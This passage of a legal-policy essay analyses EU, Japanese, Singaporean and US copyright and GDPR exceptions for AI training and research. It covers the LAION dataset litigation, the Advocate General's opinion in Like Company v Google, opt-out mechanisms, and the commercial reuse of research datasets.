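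### The plain-language rights reservation

Rightholders cannot opt out of section 60d, so the agency's ban on bots would not have helped Kneschke however the agency had worded it. The ban mattered only for section 44b, and the two courts disagreed about its effect there.

The Regional Court thought the reservation was probably valid but did not decide the issue. It took "machine-readable" to mean that a machine could understand the text, and thought a sentence in ordinary English could qualify. The court relied on the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to identify rights reservations, including with state-of-the-art technology. The judges thought it would be contradictory to let AI companies mine texts to build ever better language software without expecting them to use such software to read a notice. They also noted that LAION had already used a program that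 processed image descriptions.

The Higher Regional Court agreed that Kneschke could rely on a reservation made by his agency, and that a machine had to be able to interpret it. But it held that this one failed, for several reasons:

- The relevant date was the download in 2021, so the abilities of later tools such as ChatGPT were irrelevant.
- Kneschke had to prove that his reservation was machine-readable at that time, and he did not.
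- Software that could compare a picture with a caption could not necessarily make sense of long terms of use.
- The terms did not mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to infer that the ban on bots covered it.

Kneschke also argued that someone could easily have written a suitable program in 2021. According to Bird & Bird, the court rejected the argument as too late and did not decide whether a data miner might have to develop its own software.

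Critics of the Regional Court's approach have a practical point, because a data miner handling billions of pages needs a signal it can check without legal review. Manteghi doubts that all machines can interpret legal terms correctly and uniformly. But a standard that accepts only technical codes puts the whole burden on photographers, many of whom have no control over the website that shows their work.

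The Higher Regional Court's reasoning depends on when the copying took place. It is unlikely to help a company that ignores a plain-language notice when scraping the same website in 2026, because language models can now read terms of use easily.

The court also used the opt-out in a way that is hard to reconcile with the research exception. EU law allows copyright exceptions only in special cases, and only if they neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably prejudice the rightholder. Bird & Bird reports that the court found no unreasonable prejudice partly because Kneschke could have opted out and had not done so effectively. That reasoning works under section 44b but not under section 60d, which has no opt-out. Under section 60d, a court has to rely on the other reasons, that the copy was necessary for the analysis and that LAION acted non-commercially.

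### If a company funded or controlled the dataset builder

Kneschke tried to show that LAION was too close to industry. One of its co-founders worked for Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, as head of machine learning operations, and another member worked there as a researcher. Stability AI had also provided computing power early on. In a 2021 chat, LAION's co-founder apparently agreed to give a company early access to a smaller dataset in return for $5,000.

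The Regional Court held that neither the employees' second roles nor the chat proved decisive influence. It therefore left open whether a promise of early access would count as preferential access. Manteghi criticises this part of the judgment as unexplained. The Higher Regional Court gave fuller reasons. It held that providing money or computing power does not amount to structural control over a research agenda, and that control by LAION's members would count only if they exercised it as representatives of their employers.

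The distinction is sensible, since Recital 11 expects companies to contribute resources. But the rightholder must prove that a company runs the non-profit, and will seldom be able to. The contracts, budgets and minutes that would show who makes the decisions are normally not available to rightholders.

The courts did not have to decide the harder variants. The table applies the wording of Article 2(1) to four of them.

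| Arrangement | Decisive influence | Preferential access | Likely result under Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company donates money or computing power, and everyone gets the dataset at once | No | No | The exception applies, as in Hamburg |
| A company pays for early access but has no say in the work | No | Yes | The exception probably applies, but selling access casts doubt on the non-profit basis |
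| A company appoints the board, and everyone gets the dataset at once | Yes | No | The exception applies on the wording, but a court may doubt that research is the primary goal |
| A company appoints the board and gets the dataset first | Yes | Yes | The exception does not apply |

The gap is largest in the third arrangement. A company that controls a non-profit does not need early access if it can decide what the non-profit collects. It can have a dataset built for its next model, let everyone download it on the same day, and gain far more than anyone else, especially if few others can afford the computing power to use it. It is unclear whether this is "preferential access". A court could close the gap by reading the state aid rules' independence requirement into the copyright directive.

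A dataset builder that lost research status could still rely on Article 4, which has stricter terms on opt-outs, contracts and storage. The Higher Regional Court also accepted LAION's section 44b defence, so LAION would have won against Kneschke even under a company's control. On the Regional Court's view of the opt-out, a company-controlled LAION would probably have lost. A company's influence over a dataset builder therefore matters most where rightholders have opted out effectively.

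### The three test projects

The training project cannot use Article 3, since the company that runs the forum is not a research organisation and sells access to its chatbot. The company might fund a non-profit foundation to compile the forum's posts into a public dataset. If the foundation itself decided its research agenda, its copying could qualify. But a useful text dataset has to contain the posts, not just links to them, and publishing them would need a separate justification. Article 3 would also not cover the copies the company made when it trained the chatbot.

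The in-house safety study does not qualify for the exemption for the same reason, however good the science is. The company could ask a university to do the study instead. Recital 11 would allow the university to use the company's tools, and the company could pay for the work as long as it did not both control the university and see the results first.

The outside audit qualifies if a university carries it out. A consultancy that audits for a fee and pays its profits to its owners normally does not qualify. Under the Hamburg rulings, a small non-profit association without academic status can also count as a research organisation, even if it receives outside funding. But it could lose the exception if that funding gave a company control over it. Auditors often have good reason to tell a company about dangerous flaws before they publish, and if that company controlled the auditor, the advance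 notice could count as preferential access.

### The Federal Court of Justice

The Higher Regional Court allowed a further appeal because the legal questions were important, and Kneschke confirmed in December 2025 that he was appealing (Preiss, 2025, *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals*). The Federal Court scheduled the hearing for 3 September 2026 (case I ZR 281/25), according to its press release.

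According to AFP's report in Unternehmen-Heute, *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, emphasised at the hearing that day that the case was only about the dataset, so it did not matter whether anyone later trained AI on it. He confirmed that the download was a copy and said the question was whether LAION had a justification for it.

The lawyer for the photographer Kneschke argued that LAION had not carried out data mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data and LAION had compared one image with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining. Kneschke's argument has little support in section 44b, which expressly covers the analysis of a single work. He would need a narrower reading of the directive, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the directive means.

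Koch explained that the Federal Court has to refer open questions about the directive to the Court of Justice. AFP reported that it was still unclear whether the court would do so. Six days later, Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the court as "poised" to refer the case, with TDM, machine-readable opt-outs and research exemptions at issue.

The judges said at the hearing that they would announce the date of their decision later. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reported on 23 November that the decision would come on 17 December 2026. The court's press release from May gives only the date of the hearing, so the December date is best treated as provisional. If the judges refer the case, they will send questions to the Court of Justice and rule on the photograph only after it answers.

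That could take well over a year. Like Company v Google, another copyright case about AI, has a 2025 case number but reached its advisory opinion only on 3 November 2026. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) treated the questions about training as hypothetical. The European Commission is meanwhile reviewing the directive, so lawmakers may start to rewrite the exceptions before the Court of Justice explains what a research organisation is.

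## Copyright exceptions open to commercial developers

A company that cannot qualify as a research organisation may still be able to rely on other copyright exceptions. The EU, Japan and Singapore each have one that covers commercial copying, whether or not it is for research. The United States has the more flexible doctrine of fair use, under which courts consider whether the use is commercial and whether it is for research, along with other factors.

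### Whether Article 4 covers training

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone mine works that rightholders have not reserved. The directive defines mining as any automated technique that analyses digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns, trends and correlations. Because the directive predates the widespread use of chatbots, lawyers disagree about whether training a generative model counts as mining.

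The EU definition of text and data mining describes training fairly well, since a language model learns which words tend to follow which. The AI Act supports this reading because it requires model providers to respect reservations under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, which would make little sense if Article 4 never covered training. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026) concludes that the exception authorises training wherever there is no valid opt-out.

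Critics reply that generative models produce not just information but also text and images that can replace the originals. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* therefore finds the exception incompatible with the rule that copyright exceptions must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that some AI development also fails to meet the exceptions' own conditions.

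National courts and legislators have not settled whether the mining exception in Article 4 covers AI training. The Munich Regional Court excluded the copies that a developer makes during training from the exception. The Budapest Court of Appeal has treated large-scale scraping and indexing as mining under Article 4, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), but scraping comes before training. In September 2025, Italy passed a law that permits mining "through artificial intelligence models and systems, including generative AI", under its existing exceptions. Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer group, reads the law as clarifying those exceptions, not adding a new one.

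### The opinion in Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice could have answered the question. Like Company, a Hungarian business whose news portals earn money from advertising, sued Google, claiming that Google had trained the Gemini chatbot on the company's articles and repeated their contents in Gemini's answers. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the company's main example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a 25-metre pool that the article did not mention.

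Like Company relied on the right that EU law gives press publishers, not on copyright in the articles. It also argued that AI training fell outside the mining exception in Article 4, partly because training was not legitimate scientific research (Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*). Article 4 does not require a research purpose. If the Court accepted the argument, companies would need research status to use the only EU mining exception that lawmakers designed to apply without it.

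Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he proposes that the Court reject the two questions about training as hypothetical. Nobody has shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the publishers' right covers.

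He nevertheless answered them for completeness. Szpunar considers that training does involve copying protected works, contrary to Bonadio's main argument, but that the mining exception permits this as a rule. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, describes two conditions:

- Developers need lawful access. They may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get around technical protection.
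- They must respect opt-outs. For online works, these have to be machine-readable.

A chatbot answer that reuses a publisher's wording so closely that readers no longer need the article can infringe the publisher's right, even if the chatbot was trained lawfully.

The passage on training carries less weight than headlines suggest. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, and Szpunar warned that his views on the hypothetical questions were partly provisional. If the judges follow his advice, they will not rule on training. They had set no date for judgment when he delivered the opinion, and Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, still described the case as pending on 16 November.

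The EU Court of Justice's next chance to rule on generative AI may come from two further Hungarian references, Manchester United Fanatics Klub (C-806/26) and Mobilguru (C-829/26), which the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais mentions in *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026). Germany's Federal Court of Justice might also refer the LAION case to the EU court.

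### How an opt-out works

Most website owners who want to opt out use robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated visitors should not access. Szpunar accepts it as a valid reservation, along with Google-Extended, Google's label for refusing the use of a site's content in its AI. A sentence in a website's terms of use could also be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it. The Hamburg appeal court reasoned similarly in the LAION case.

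Opting out of AI training is becoming easier for website operators. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt opt-out signal. The European Commission has also consulted on standard opt-out protocols to help AI providers meet their duties under the AI Act (Knowledgespeak's *European Commission launches consultation on text and data mining opt-out protocols*).

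The system works much less well for an author who doesn't control a website. Garrigues, a law firm, gives the example of a small creator whose work circulates by email or messaging app, where robots.txt has no effect. It recommends signals inside the file itself, such as a data mining field in a photograph's metadata. An author also has trouble finding out whether a developer respected the signal. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar refers rightholders to the summary of training data that the AI Act requires. However, a summary is unlikely to show whether a developer copied a particular photograph.

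Even publishers that can refuse may gain little from doing so. Schrepel disputes a central premise of the opinion, that publishers are able to bargain, and notes that no competition authority has made such a finding. If he is right, publishers can use the opt-out to keep their articles out of a model but not to get paid for including them.

### Japan and Singapore

Japan has one of the widest exceptions. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows anyone to use a work in any way, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it. Enjoyment includes reading a novel for its story but not counting its words to find patterns. The article gives data analysis as an example of a permitted purpose and does not distinguish between commercial and non-commercial users. It has no opt-out and does not expressly require lawful access.

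Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act does not cover uses that unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. Guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs in 2024 gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for use in data analysis. The agency also considers that the article does not apply if a developer has a second purpose that involves enjoyment of the work, such as training a model on one illustrator's pictures so that it reproduces their creative expression. A developer's commercial motive is irrelevant to both limits, except that copying to compete with the owner's own product is more likely to cause prejudice.

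Singapore's exception is narrower but more precise. Section 244 of the Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", which includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. The Act illustrates this with images used to train a program to recognise images. The user must:

- have lawful access to the material, which a person who gets around a paywall does not have
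- use the copies for no other purpose
- not supply them to others, except to verify the results or for collaborative research or study related to the analysis
- avoid infringing sources, subject to exceptions for users who did not know

Businesses can rely on section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 as freely as universities can. Contract terms that exclude the section are void, whereas a publisher can exclude the EU's Article 4 exception by contract. Research matters only in the rule on sharing copies. A company may train a commercial model on its copies, but it may give the dataset to another company only to verify the results of its analysis or for collaborative research or study related to the purpose of that analysis.

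Developers could try to avoid EU copyright opt-outs by training in Japan or Singapore. The preamble to the AI Act states that anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU should respect those opt-outs wherever the training took place. But a preamble creates no obligation on its own, and it is doubtful that EU copyright law applies to copying in another country.

### Fair use in the United States

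American developers have no specific mining exception and rely on fair use, a defence in the Copyright Act of 1976. The statute lists research among the purposes that may be fair, alongside criticism and teaching. A court then weighs four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for non-profit education
2. the nature of the work
3. how much of it the user took
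4. the effect on the market for the work or its value

A research purpose therefore helps a defendant but does not decide the case. In American Geophysical Union v Texaco (1994), a federal appeals court ruled against an oil company whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their work. The scientists were doing real research, but for a company's benefit, and publishers had a workable way to sell them licences.

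The US Copyright Office also treated fair use as a matter of degree in a 2025 report on generative AI. It considered non-commercial research likely to be fair if the model did not reproduce the works. At the other extreme, it thought a company goes beyond fair use if it copies vast numbers of works to produce content that competes with them, especially if it accesses the works illegally.

By July 2025, two lower courts had accepted that training could be fair use (Verfassungsblog, 2025). In Bartz v Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training a language model on books was fair use, as was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. He refused to extend this to the millions of pirated books that the company had downloaded for a permanent library. He doubted that anyone could justify pirating books they could have bought, whatever they later did with them. Anthropic later agreed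 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in Kadrey v Meta, but mainly because the 13 authors had not produced meaningful evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He thought unlicensed training would be unlawful in many other cases, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals.

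The first appeal decision went against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool using Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court decisions. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright protection and that Ross had not made fair use of them. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the judges cared less about the training itself than about the purpose of the trained system, which was to compete with Westlaw.

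An American company could describe its training as an experiment and still lose a copyright case because of the resulting product. The Hamburg courts, by contrast, judged LAION's dataset separately from any model that others might train on it.

As of late 2026, American courts have issued one appeal ruling against a developer that competed directly with the copyright holder, and two trial rulings in favor of makers of general-purpose models. These outcomes are compatible if they depend mainly on harm to the market. But the appeal ruling came from the Third Circuit, so it binds courts only in a few eastern states and the Virgin Islands, not in California. It also concerned a legal search tool, which differs a good deal from a chatbot that writes novels.

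| Rule | Does commercial use matter? | Can the rightholder refuse? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4 | No | Yes, by a rights reservation or a contract | Lawful access; copies kept only as long as mining requires |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Not in itself | No formal opt-out | No purpose of enjoyment; no unreasonable prejudice |
| Singapore, section 244 | No | No, and contract terms to that effect are void | Lawful access; strict limits on sharing copies |
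| US, fair use | Yes, as one consideration | No formal opt-out | Depends on all four factors, and market harm may decide |

### Whether a general exception reduces the pressure on research

Commercial developers have less reason to claim to be doing science if they may copy works openly. In Singapore and Japan, for example, a developer gains almost nothing in copyright law by calling its work research, so courts seldom need to decide whether a training run counts as science. Universities benefit too, because nobody has to separate their research from a company's. But the UK's only specific mining exception is for non-commercial research, so a company that wants to mine works without a licence has a strong reason to seek a wider exception.

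The case against this view is that Article 4 has three disadvantages for developers that research status removes: rightholders can opt out, contracts can exclude mining, and developers cannot build a permanent archive. These mattered little while few websites reserved their content. As opting out comes to require only one standard signal, fewer works will be available under Article 4, and the professional journalism and images that developers value most will probably be the first withdrawn. The research exception will then be worth more because rightholders cannot opt out of it.

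The opt-out argument seems stronger for the EU, but Article 3 also depends on who does the copying, so a company has to find or create an eligible body to build its dataset. This puts pressure on the definition of a research organisation and the treatment of datasets that leave one, and much less on the meaning of "research". A new research exception without an institutional test would put more pressure on that meaning.

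Abolishing the opt-out would remove the incentive, but rightholders would then bear the whole burden. Licensing is another option, but the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a hasty judgment could produce a licensing economy in which multinationals, mostly from outside Europe, offer AI as a service, while the questions of creators' consent and income remain unresolved.

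None of these exceptions affects the GDPR, so even if copyright law did not restrict mining at all, a company that holds its users' posts would still have an incentive to stretch the GDPR's concept of scientific research.

### The three test projects under each rule

If Szpunar is right, the training project has a good case under Article 4. The company has lawful access to the posts because it hosts them, and its purpose is irrelevant. Users own the copyright in their posts and may reserve their rights, but the website's operator controls robots.txt, the usual tool for doing so. A user who wants to keep her posts away from the forum's chatbot therefore has to rely on the forum to use that tool. She might instead write a reservation into her profile or posts, and the company would find it hard to argue that this isn't machine-readable, since it sells a chatbot that can read text.

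If a company trained a chatbot on users' posts from an online forum, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act would cover the training unless the company trained the model to reproduce, for example, the expression in a popular contributor's stories. In Singapore, the company could train on the posts and sell access to the chatbot, but not sell the dataset. In the United States, it would argue fair use because a chatbot hardly replaces a discussion between strangers. Few users could show market harm, and most would have to register their posts with the Copyright Office before suing over American works.

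The in-house safety study can also rely on Article 4, although it cannot use the research exception. Opt-outs could still damage the study. If users from one group reserve their posts more often than others, the company will be looking for unequal treatment in a distorted sample, and it cannot use the reserved posts even to check for the distortion. The exceptions in Japan and Singapore avoid this problem, and Singapore's also allows the company to give copies to an outside reviewer who verifies the results. An American court would probably view bias research favorably if the copies stay inside the company.

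The outside audit mostly needs to save and analyse a chatbot's answers, some of which may contain passages from protected works. Article 4 allows a consultancy to do this, just as it allows a university. It is uncertain whether an author's reservation on her own website still counts when a chatbot repeats her text to an auditor, but a university avoids the question by relying on Article 3. Neither exception covers publishing the passages in the final report, for which an auditor would normally rely on the right to quote. The exceptions in Japan and Singapore also cover analysis but not publication. Fair use could cover both in the United States, where the statute lists criticism and research among its purposes.

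### The Commission's plans for a research exception

The European Commission opened a call for evidence on 13 May 2026 for what it calls a targeted initiative on copyright, according to LIBER (2026), an association of research libraries. It is reviewing the 2019 directive, and one possible result is a research exception that works the same way in every member state. The Brussels Times' *New EU report exposes trade-offs in boosting access to scientific research* reports that a study the Commission backed in May 2024 proposed two options, a harmonised exception and a right for scientists to share their published articles more widely.

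Article 5(3)(a) of the 2001 copyright directive lets member states adopt an exception for scientific research, but only as far as a non-commercial purpose justifies the use. According to the European University Association's *EUA response to the call for evidence*, the call acknowledges that countries have implemented this exception unevenly. The library organisations LIBER and EIFL both want a mandatory exception. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, made a similar request in a separate consultation on EU research policy. Its *Submission to the open consultation on the ERA Act* (2026) asked for an exception that covers all exclusive rights and that contracts cannot override.

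Commercial research has a minor place in the Commission's plans so far. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules*, the Commission is treating generative AI mainly as a matter of licensing and payment for creators, while making it easier for developers to access protected works, and is considering options for research separately. A company laboratory that does research and develops AI does not fit neatly into either category. The copyright consultation included research institutions, while an earlier economic study by the Commission's research department also approached individual researchers and funders, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Europe’s next copyright reform moves a step closer to reality*.

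Some researchers want to remove the requirement that research be non-commercial. *Towards a European Research Freedom Act* calls such requirements outdated, and with reason, because a university spin-off or a project with an industrial partner can lose the benefit of an exception even though it does just as much science. COMMUNIA's *Submission to the Call for Evidence* (2026) adds that public-interest AI projects do not know how the existing text and data mining exceptions apply to them.

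The Commission has not yet chosen a definition, and its effect will depend on how the conditions are combined. An exception limited to non-commercial research would exclude the training project and probably the in-house safety study, leaving them subject to opt-outs under Article 4. An exception open to companies, with no opt-out, would help the safety study but give every developer a strong reason to describe training as research.

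If the Commission wants to help commercial safety research without giving developers that incentive, it could open the exception to companies only for copies that never enter a product's training data. The in-house safety study could meet that condition because it needs the posts only to trace where bias comes from, but the final run of the training project could not.

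## Data collected for research and later used commercially

Critics speak of data laundering when a university or non-profit collects data under a research exemption and a company then uses the data, or a model trained on them, commercially. Andy Baio, an American technology writer, brought the term into the AI debate in a September 2022 blog essay. One of his examples was Make-A-Video, a Meta system that generated short videos from text. Meta had trained it partly on a dataset of 10 million preview clips from the picture agency Shutterstock, compiled by researchers at the University of Oxford. Willison (2022), in *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos*, describes a public search engine he built for the clips. Baio argued that companies avoid accountability for data collection by leaving it to academics.

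The comparison with money laundering fits only partly, because a money launderer hides where the money came from, whereas Meta named its datasets in a paper. The law allowed the data to be collected on the condition that the collection served research, and that condition is lost when the data is used commercially.

### Laundering, open science and technology transfer

Universities routinely transfer research results to businesses, for example by licensing patents or when their staff found companies. AI owes a great deal to such transfers. According to TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, researchers at two German universities, LMU Munich and Heidelberg, developed the technique behind Stable Diffusion. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* traces the use of very large datasets, including copyrighted works, to university researchers who discovered that more data produced better models.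 A company that reads about this discovery and gathers its own data has taken only an idea, and it has the same legal duties as anyone else who gathers data.

Researchers who practise open science publish their data as well as their findings so that others can check their work. Companies can download this data too, so commercial use alone doesn't make something data laundering. A better test is whether the company receives something it could not lawfully have collected itself on the same terms.

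By that test, LAION-5B is a less clear case than critics suggest. Lewis Silkin's *How to opt out your images from use in AI training* notes that developers who use it have to download the images themselves, so they need their own legal justification for copying them. MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's dataset of photographs of celebrities and other public figures, is a clearer case because it contained the images themselves.

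### Where the law looks at purpose again

The data usually change hands in a fixed order, and copyright law and the GDPR check the purpose at different points.

| Step | EU copyright law | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| A university or non-profit collects the data | Checks purpose: Article 3 requires scientific research by a research organisation | Checks purpose: research status softens several duties |
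| It releases them to the public | Article 3 does not permit publishing the copies, whatever the purpose; links avoid the problem | Checks purpose: the presumption of compatibility depends on what the recipient will do |
| A company trains a model | Does not check purpose: Article 4 covers commercial mining, subject to opt-outs | Checks purpose: the company needs a legal basis, and non-research use brings back the compatibility test |
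| The company sells access | Does not check purpose: what matters is whether the model or its answers contain copies | Applies only if the model or its answers contain personal data |

In the United States, by contrast, a court weighing fair use can take the commercial purpose into account at any step.

On paper, the GDPR is stricter than copyright law. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, when one organisation gives personal data to another for the recipient's own scientific research, neither has to test whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Both still need a legal basis and, if the data are sensitive, an exception to Article 9's ban on processing them. The compatibility test applies again if someone later uses the data for anything other than research.

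This rule assumes that whoever shares the data knows who the recipient is and what it intends to do. A university that puts a dataset on a public website does not know either of these things. It could ask applicants to describe their projects, as the EDPB suggests for research databases, but then the dataset would no longer be open. A company that downloads the data could also argue that it is collecting them for the first time, like any scraper, so its use does not have to be compatible with an earlier purpose. The guidelines do not address that argument.

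The EDPB comes closest to addressing the commercial reuse of research data in an example about cancer research. A drug company, several university hospitals and a research institute share patient data to study a treatment for lymphoma. When the joint research ends, the company starts developing its own product to treat side effects. The EDPB makes the company solely responsible for the data it uses in that project, but does not explain whether the project still counts as research or whether the company must carry out the compatibility test.

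When a trained model is put to commercial use, much depends on what it contains. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that a company deploying someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully, if the model still contains personal data. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, and earlier unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. UK copyright law may lead to a similar result. The English High Court held in 2025 that Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, were not infringing copies (Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). That was a first-instance ruling on a model that Stability AI had trained outside the UK.

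### Commercial models trained on research datasets

The best-documented commercial use is that of LAION-5B. In *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues "strongly recommend" using it only for academic research in its current form, and advise against using it in deployed systems without carefully studying how the resulting models behave. They report that Stable Diffusion's developers had already trained on parts of it. Willison found that Meta's paper on Make-A-Video cites a subset of 2.3 billion images. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* also lists the image generator Midjourney as a user of the dataset, and concludes that developers have largely ignored the warning. It can only guess that companies may have trained hundreds of other commercial models on LAION-5B, because most developers do not disclose their data.

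Ignoring the warning broke no promise, however, because it was only advice and LAION released its list of links under a licence that allows commercial use. LAION-5B therefore shows that research data reach commercial products easily, but it is little evidence of whether companies break research-only terms.

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) analysed 946 papers that cited three well-known collections of pictures of people or their derivatives, meaning altered copies, relabelled versions and models already trained on them. Microsoft had withdrawn one of the collections, MS-Celeb-1M, in 2019. The makers of another, DukeMTMC, a set of videos of people on the Duke University campus, withdrew it the same year, and one of them admitted that the project had violated the university's ethics rules. Among the papers published in 2020, Peng and colleagues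 still found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, mostly through derivatives. They treat these numbers as minimums because they sampled only a fifth of the citing papers.

The licence on the MS-Celeb-1M dataset allowed only non-commercial research. Peng and colleagues examined 21 public code repositories offering models trained on it. Only three repeated that restriction, and the other 18 used licences that permit commercial use. The researchers also read 14 forum discussions in which people asked whether they could sell products built on such models. One person replied that nearly everyone assumes dataset licences do not extend to trained models, because the opposite would be "extremely inconvenient". Peng and colleagues call this part of their evidence tentative and anecdotal. They studied published papers and code, so they could not count the companies that sold such products.

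*Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) reports that a research group at Imperial College London still offered a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M after Microsoft had taken down the original. *FunFace* (2026), a face recognition paper, still uses training data derived from MS-Celeb-1M. It acknowledges the withdrawal and says the data allows comparison with earlier work, which is a valid scientific reason but also makes withdrawn benchmarks hard to retire. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) found that 69% of the photographs in another dataset, MegaFace, had licences barring commercial use, yet companies had obtained the dataset.

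### Audits of dataset licences

In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning and legal researchers, published its first audit, which traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources and compared the original licences with those shown on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%, so a developer who wanted to respect a research-only licence would often not have known it existed.

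Its audit of December 2024 covered almost 4,000 datasets of text, speech and video. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring data laundering, since it shows how many restrictions are lost between the source and the dataset. But the audit counts lost restrictions of every kind, and does not show how many of the collectors relied on a research exemption or which datasets companies later used.

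Smaller studies suggest that the problem starts with how researchers document their work. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* examined 238 papers that introduced datasets at a leading machine learning conference and found that it was often unclear where the data came from.

### A lawsuit over academic video data

In January 2026, three YouTube creators sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in California (*Ted Entertainment Inc. v. Snap*, 2026). They allege that Snap downloaded YouTube videos using HD-VILA-100M, a list that identifies about 100 million clips by video and time, and trained a commercial video generator on them, although the licences on the datasets it used allowed only academic or non-commercial use. Nieman Lab (2025) reported that video datasets used by Microsoft, Meta, Snap, Runway and ByteDance included the channels of major news publishers.

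The creators are suing under a US law against getting around technical protection, in this case YouTube's barriers to downloading, rather than over the dataset licence. They had little choice, because the licence is between the dataset's makers and its users, and the creators are not party to it. Most YouTube creators have also not registered their videos with the US Copyright Office, so they could not sue for ordinary infringement. These are only allegations, but they show how little a research-only licence protects the people whose material it covers.

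### Royal Free and DeepMind

In the best-known British case, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave Google's AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients in 2015. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. In July 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that the trust had broken data protection law. The trust had not told patients enough about this use of their records, patients would not reasonably have expected it, and the ICO was not satisfied that a safety test needed so many records. The trust had to sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. The ICO did not fine the trust or stop the use of the app.

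Critics of data laundering often cite the case, but the trust and DeepMind described the project as direct patient care, for which British hospitals can assume consent, and did not rely on a research exemption. The National Data Guardian, an adviser to the health service, considered direct care an inappropriate basis for testing an app. Like research in the other cases, patient care was a broad legal category that covered the development of a company's product, so a tighter definition of research would not have prevented the project.

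The ICO made its findings against the trust and not DeepMind, because the trust was the controller and DeepMind only processed the records on its behalf. In research partnerships generally, a hospital or university that remains formally in charge is also held responsible if a company's use of the data turns out to be unlawful.

### Public projects that avoid the research exception

If data laundering were easy and common, we would expect research bodies that build AI models for business to rely on the research exception. Kangxin's *Copyright exceptions and fair use defences for AI training* warns that they might, because Article 3 lets research organisations work with commercial developers. Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) found something close to the opposite in *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, for which they interviewed eight people from seven projects,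 most of them publicly funded. Five of the projects relied on the EU's text and data mining exceptions.

The partners behind PLLUM, a family of Polish language models, were all research institutions, so they could have used Article 3. They chose Article 4 because businesses would be able to use the finished model. SOOFI, a German consortium, started with Article 3 and switched to Article 4 for the same reason. Two other projects kept to Article 3 but respected opt-outs. GAMS, a Slovenian project, was the only one that relied on Article 3 and was not reported to respect opt-outs.

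The sample is small and consists of projects that care about their reputation and answer to public funders, so we can learn little from it about start-ups or large companies. It does show that the legal risk of laundering deters the most cautious organisations. Their caution takes considerable resources, and one interviewee estimated that filtering out works with written opt-outs would use a significant part of the project's total computing budget.

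### Research-only licences

A research-only licence is free to attach and deters careful developers. GPT-NL, a Dutch language model project in the same set of interviews, trained without Wikipedia because it was unclear whether Wikipedia's licence, which requires people to share adaptations on the same terms, would extend to the model. If a licence that permissive can deter a developer, an explicit ban on commercial use presumably can too.

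A non-commercial licence binds only the people who accept it, so it does little against someone who receives a copy of the dataset without the licence. Most licences also do not mention trained models. ImageNet, a collection of nearly 14 million labelled images, is for non-commercial research only, yet the most popular programming tools for machine learning come with models trained on it. Peng and colleagues point to the Montreal Data License, whose terms can cover models explicitly. Someone would still have to sue to enforce those terms, and a university has little reason to spend money on a lawsuit over a dataset it gave away.

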